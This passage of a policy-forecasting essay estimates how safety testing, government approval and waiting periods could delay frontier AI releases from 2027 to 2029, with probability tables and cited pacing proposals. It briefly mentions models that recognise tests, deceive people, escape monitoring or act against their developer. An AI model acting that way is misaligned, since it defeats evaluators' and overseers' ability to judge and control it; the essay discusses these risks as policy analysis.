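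That review also supports Joshua Gans's argument for learning through use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the evidence in Anthropic's report alone probably would not have justified concluding that the risk was very low. METR accepted the conclusion partly because, in the months after the model's release, nobody had publicly reported it automating a key area of research.

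A mature test that took 4 weeks would fit easily between releases. If a regulator required the full result before release, cutting the test from 16 weeks to 4 would bring each release forward by 12 weeks. Without that requirement, if the company would have released the model after 4 weeks anyway, the better test would save no time. It might delay the release by finding a fault the old test would have missed.

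### Four forecasts for 2027 to 2029

The probabilities and delays below are original judgements, not results from a poll or formal model. Tests are "mature" when leading developers and the people who judge them accept pass marks for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and can get results within a normal release interval. "Approval" means that a leading American company needs, by law or in practice, the agreement of the government or a government-licensed body before general release of its most capable models.

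The third column gives the chance that the combination describes the United States at the end of 2029. The effects are for a typical flagship model that a company finishes under those conditions from 2027 through 2029. The last column measures time from the day most employees can use the model.

| Tests | Rules | Chance | Internal use | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
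| Immature | Open | 43% | Company chooses to wait a few weeks at most | Common for models that are good at hacking | After about 2 months (70% chance of less than 3) |
| Immature | Approval | 37% | Little delay unless the law covers it | Main way for customers to get a new model early | After about 5 months (60% chance of more than 4) |
| Mature | Approval | 13% | Short test before wide use | Brief, while the approver checks results | After about 2 months if the model passes (75% chance of less than 3) |
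| Mature | Open | 7% | Little change | Mainly for models that fail | After about 6 weeks if the model passes (65% chance of less than 2 months) |

These figures imply a 20% chance of mature tests and a 50% chance of an approval regime. The chance of mature tests is well below the 50% that the historical table would suggest, because a test for loss of control has to work on models that may recognise they are being tested. The chance would be even lower if AI systems were not doing a growing share of the research.

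The government already acted like an approver in June 2026, and leading companies are asking for parts of an approval regime. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block dangerous deployments, with limits to prevent misuse of that power. But Congress has passed none of the bills that would create such a regime, and the White House still prefers voluntary commitments.

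With immature tests and an open regime, conditions would stay much as they were in 2026. Companies' safety delays that year mostly lasted three to six weeks, and a company that waits much longer than its rivals loses customers. When a company can't tell how dangerous a model is, it can also add safeguards or choose its customers instead of waiting. A serious accident could make releases slower than forecast, which is the main reason the probability is no higher than 70%.

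Immature tests would cause the longest delays under an approval regime. An official who has no pass mark and would be blamed for a disaster will tend to ask for more evidence, as the evaluator does in Henry and Ottaviani's model. Lists of approved customers, like those for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, would become routine. But governments want the benefits of new models, and officials can accept promises instead of evidence. The Commerce Department let Fable 5 return after less than three weeks, so a delay of more than four months is only somewhat more likely than not.

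Mature tests would speed up releases most where approval is compulsory, because they would give the approver a reason to stop asking for more evidence. Viral load gave regulators such a reason for HIV drugs, and the first approval of IDx-DR gave later eye-screening companies a standard to meet. Queues for assessors could still delay releases, as they do for medical devices in Europe.

Mature tests in an open regime are the least likely combination, because a government with a trusted test would probably require companies to use it. If it didn't, most models would come out at about the same time as without the test. A model that failed would be harder to sell, since insurers could refuse to cover it and a court could ask why the company had ignored the result. The test would stop some releases, as the better test did in the open regime in the earlier Bayesian example.

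In these forecasts, better tests bring forward the general release of a model that passes them, by about three months if it needs approval and about two weeks if it doesn't. Either way, they delay the release of a model that fails, perhaps indefinitely.

### Rules that need no pass mark

Proposals for slowing AI used to depend mainly on test results. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that a developer whose model failed a set of tests would pause some of its work. Other developers would be told and pause related work too, until they met safety thresholds.

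Similarly, part of Amodei's November plan for legislation would let the government block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic's own delay to pretraining follows the same principle. Without agreed tests, such pauses could last too long or end too early.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises pauses that depend on safety cases. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and would probably let dangerous models through. They might also hold models back for so long that a hostile country overtook the United States. Westover considers letting dangerous models through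 the more serious problem.

Westover's article appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and favours a long slowdown. The group does not object to risk limits in principle. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say their best guess at the ideal system is a risk limit enforced by outside assessors, but that it would take longer to prepare and could easily go wrong. Their example is a ceiling of 1% existential risk a month, which would allow about 11% over a year. To enforce it, assessors would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk of an event that has never happened.

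A waiting period replaces that judgement with a date. The version that annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, prefers works as follows:

- The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of the model.
- For a fixed number of days, employees may use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
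- In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

An auditor can check a date far more easily than a claim about alignment. But the waiting period is the same for safe and dangerous models, and it ends too soon to catch a fault that takes four months to appear. The rule works best as a guarantee that testing happens before a model is widely used inside the company.

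Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build later ones, and would let a government agency lengthen it. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of this and similar measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the figures for waits and for Anthropic's pretraining delay, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the estimate for a limit on computing power.

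| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous abilities |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all office work can be |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |
| From January 2027, at most 15% of computing power for research on capabilities | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" |

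The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The waits have modest effects for a similar reason. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that researchers can keep using the best model already deployed, which is only slightly behind. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not an independent check.

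In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would allow "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment. If the estimates are roughly right, a 60- to 90-day wait would add far less time than that. Westover suggests that companies do AI research only with models at least six months old, while Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest nine months.

These estimates are about when new abilities arrive, and the effect on release dates could differ. A 90-day wait is longer than the nine weeks between Anthropic's releases in early 2026. A company working at that pace would finish its next model before it could use the current one for research. It would have little reason not to sell the current model in the meantime, so a waiting period for internal use could lead to an earlier general release.

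Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible while it seeks an international agreement. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A nine-month lag could use up most of that lead. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, though neither side has good evidence of how much.

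There is perhaps a 5% chance that the US government will enforce a halt of a year or more before 2030, but a weaker measure is much more likely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects an attempt to pace AI soon but complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. If that is true, politicians may choose a waiting period simply because it is easy to write into law.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

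Some critics fear that safety checks will leave the strongest models in the hands of AI companies and a few officials. Checks tied to public release do not cover the risks a model poses before then, a problem that METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) raised early. Employees could misuse an unreleased model, someone could steal it, or it could act against its developer.

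*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, argues that such checks can make matters worse if only the public release has to wait, because the company can use the model to build a stronger one while outsiders see only an older version. The essay lists the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the rules that could have this effect. Its main example is Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and still had not released to the public four months later.

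The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between companies' internal and public models to grow even without new rules. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that public release takes work on safeguards, legal review and products, which slows down a company trying to build superintelligence first. He would therefore require companies to give the public at least 90 days of access to a model before using it to build its successor.

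Patel argues, in part, that a model too dangerous for the public must also be too dangerous to use for building other models. This is convincing when the worry is that the model will deceive people or escape monitoring. It is less convincing when the worry is misuse, because an obedient model could help a stranger make a weapon and still be fairly safe with vetted employees. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding back the first models that could enable a catastrophe probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term.

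So far the gap between internal and public models is moderate. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses METR's data to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The average difference was about 5 points on Anthropic's composite index of benchmarks, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks when the government had Fable 5 withdrawn. At METR's estimate of the recent rate of improvement, 5 points is about nine weeks of progress. These figures cover one company for seven months, so they can't show whether the gap is growing in general.

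The critics' fear is most realistic if approval is required without mature tests. The chance that a leading company will spend a year or more before 2030 using a model far stronger than anything on public sale is then perhaps 40%. It is about 15% with immature tests and an open regime, and 10% with mature tests. Weighting these figures by how likely each combination is gives an overall chance of about 23%. A certificate that a company can earn in a few weeks would help keep the gap between internal and public models small, provided the company also needed it for internal use.

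### Dates to watch

The events below would change the forecasts by roughly the amounts shown. The forecasts start at a 20% chance of mature tests and a 50% chance of an approval regime by the end of 2029.

| Date | Event | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Anthropic starts its delayed pretraining and publishes the standard it applied | Mature tests up to 22% |
| 31 January 2027 | White House minimum standards include a pass mark for models, as well as company procedures | Mature tests up to 25% |
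| By mid-2027 | The planned industry testing body opens and its members accept common pass marks | Mature tests up to 30% |
| By the end of 2027 | A committee of the new Congress approves a bill requiring permission before release, with votes from both parties | Approval regime up to 65% |
| By the end of 2027 | The government forces another model off the market without publishing a standard | Approval regime up to 60%, mature tests down to 18% |
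| By the end of 2028 | Illinois's first auditors report that they cannot judge whether companies' safety frameworks are adequate | Mature tests down to 12% |
| 20 January 2029 | A new US president takes office and ends pre-release reviews | Approval regime down to 25% |

Publication dates for outside assessments are another sign of whether testing is starting to catch up with the release schedule. If METR or a similar group publishes its findings before general release for three flagship models in a row by the end of 2027, the chance of mature tests should rise to about 30%. If reviews still appear three or four months after the models they cover, the chance should fall to about 15%.
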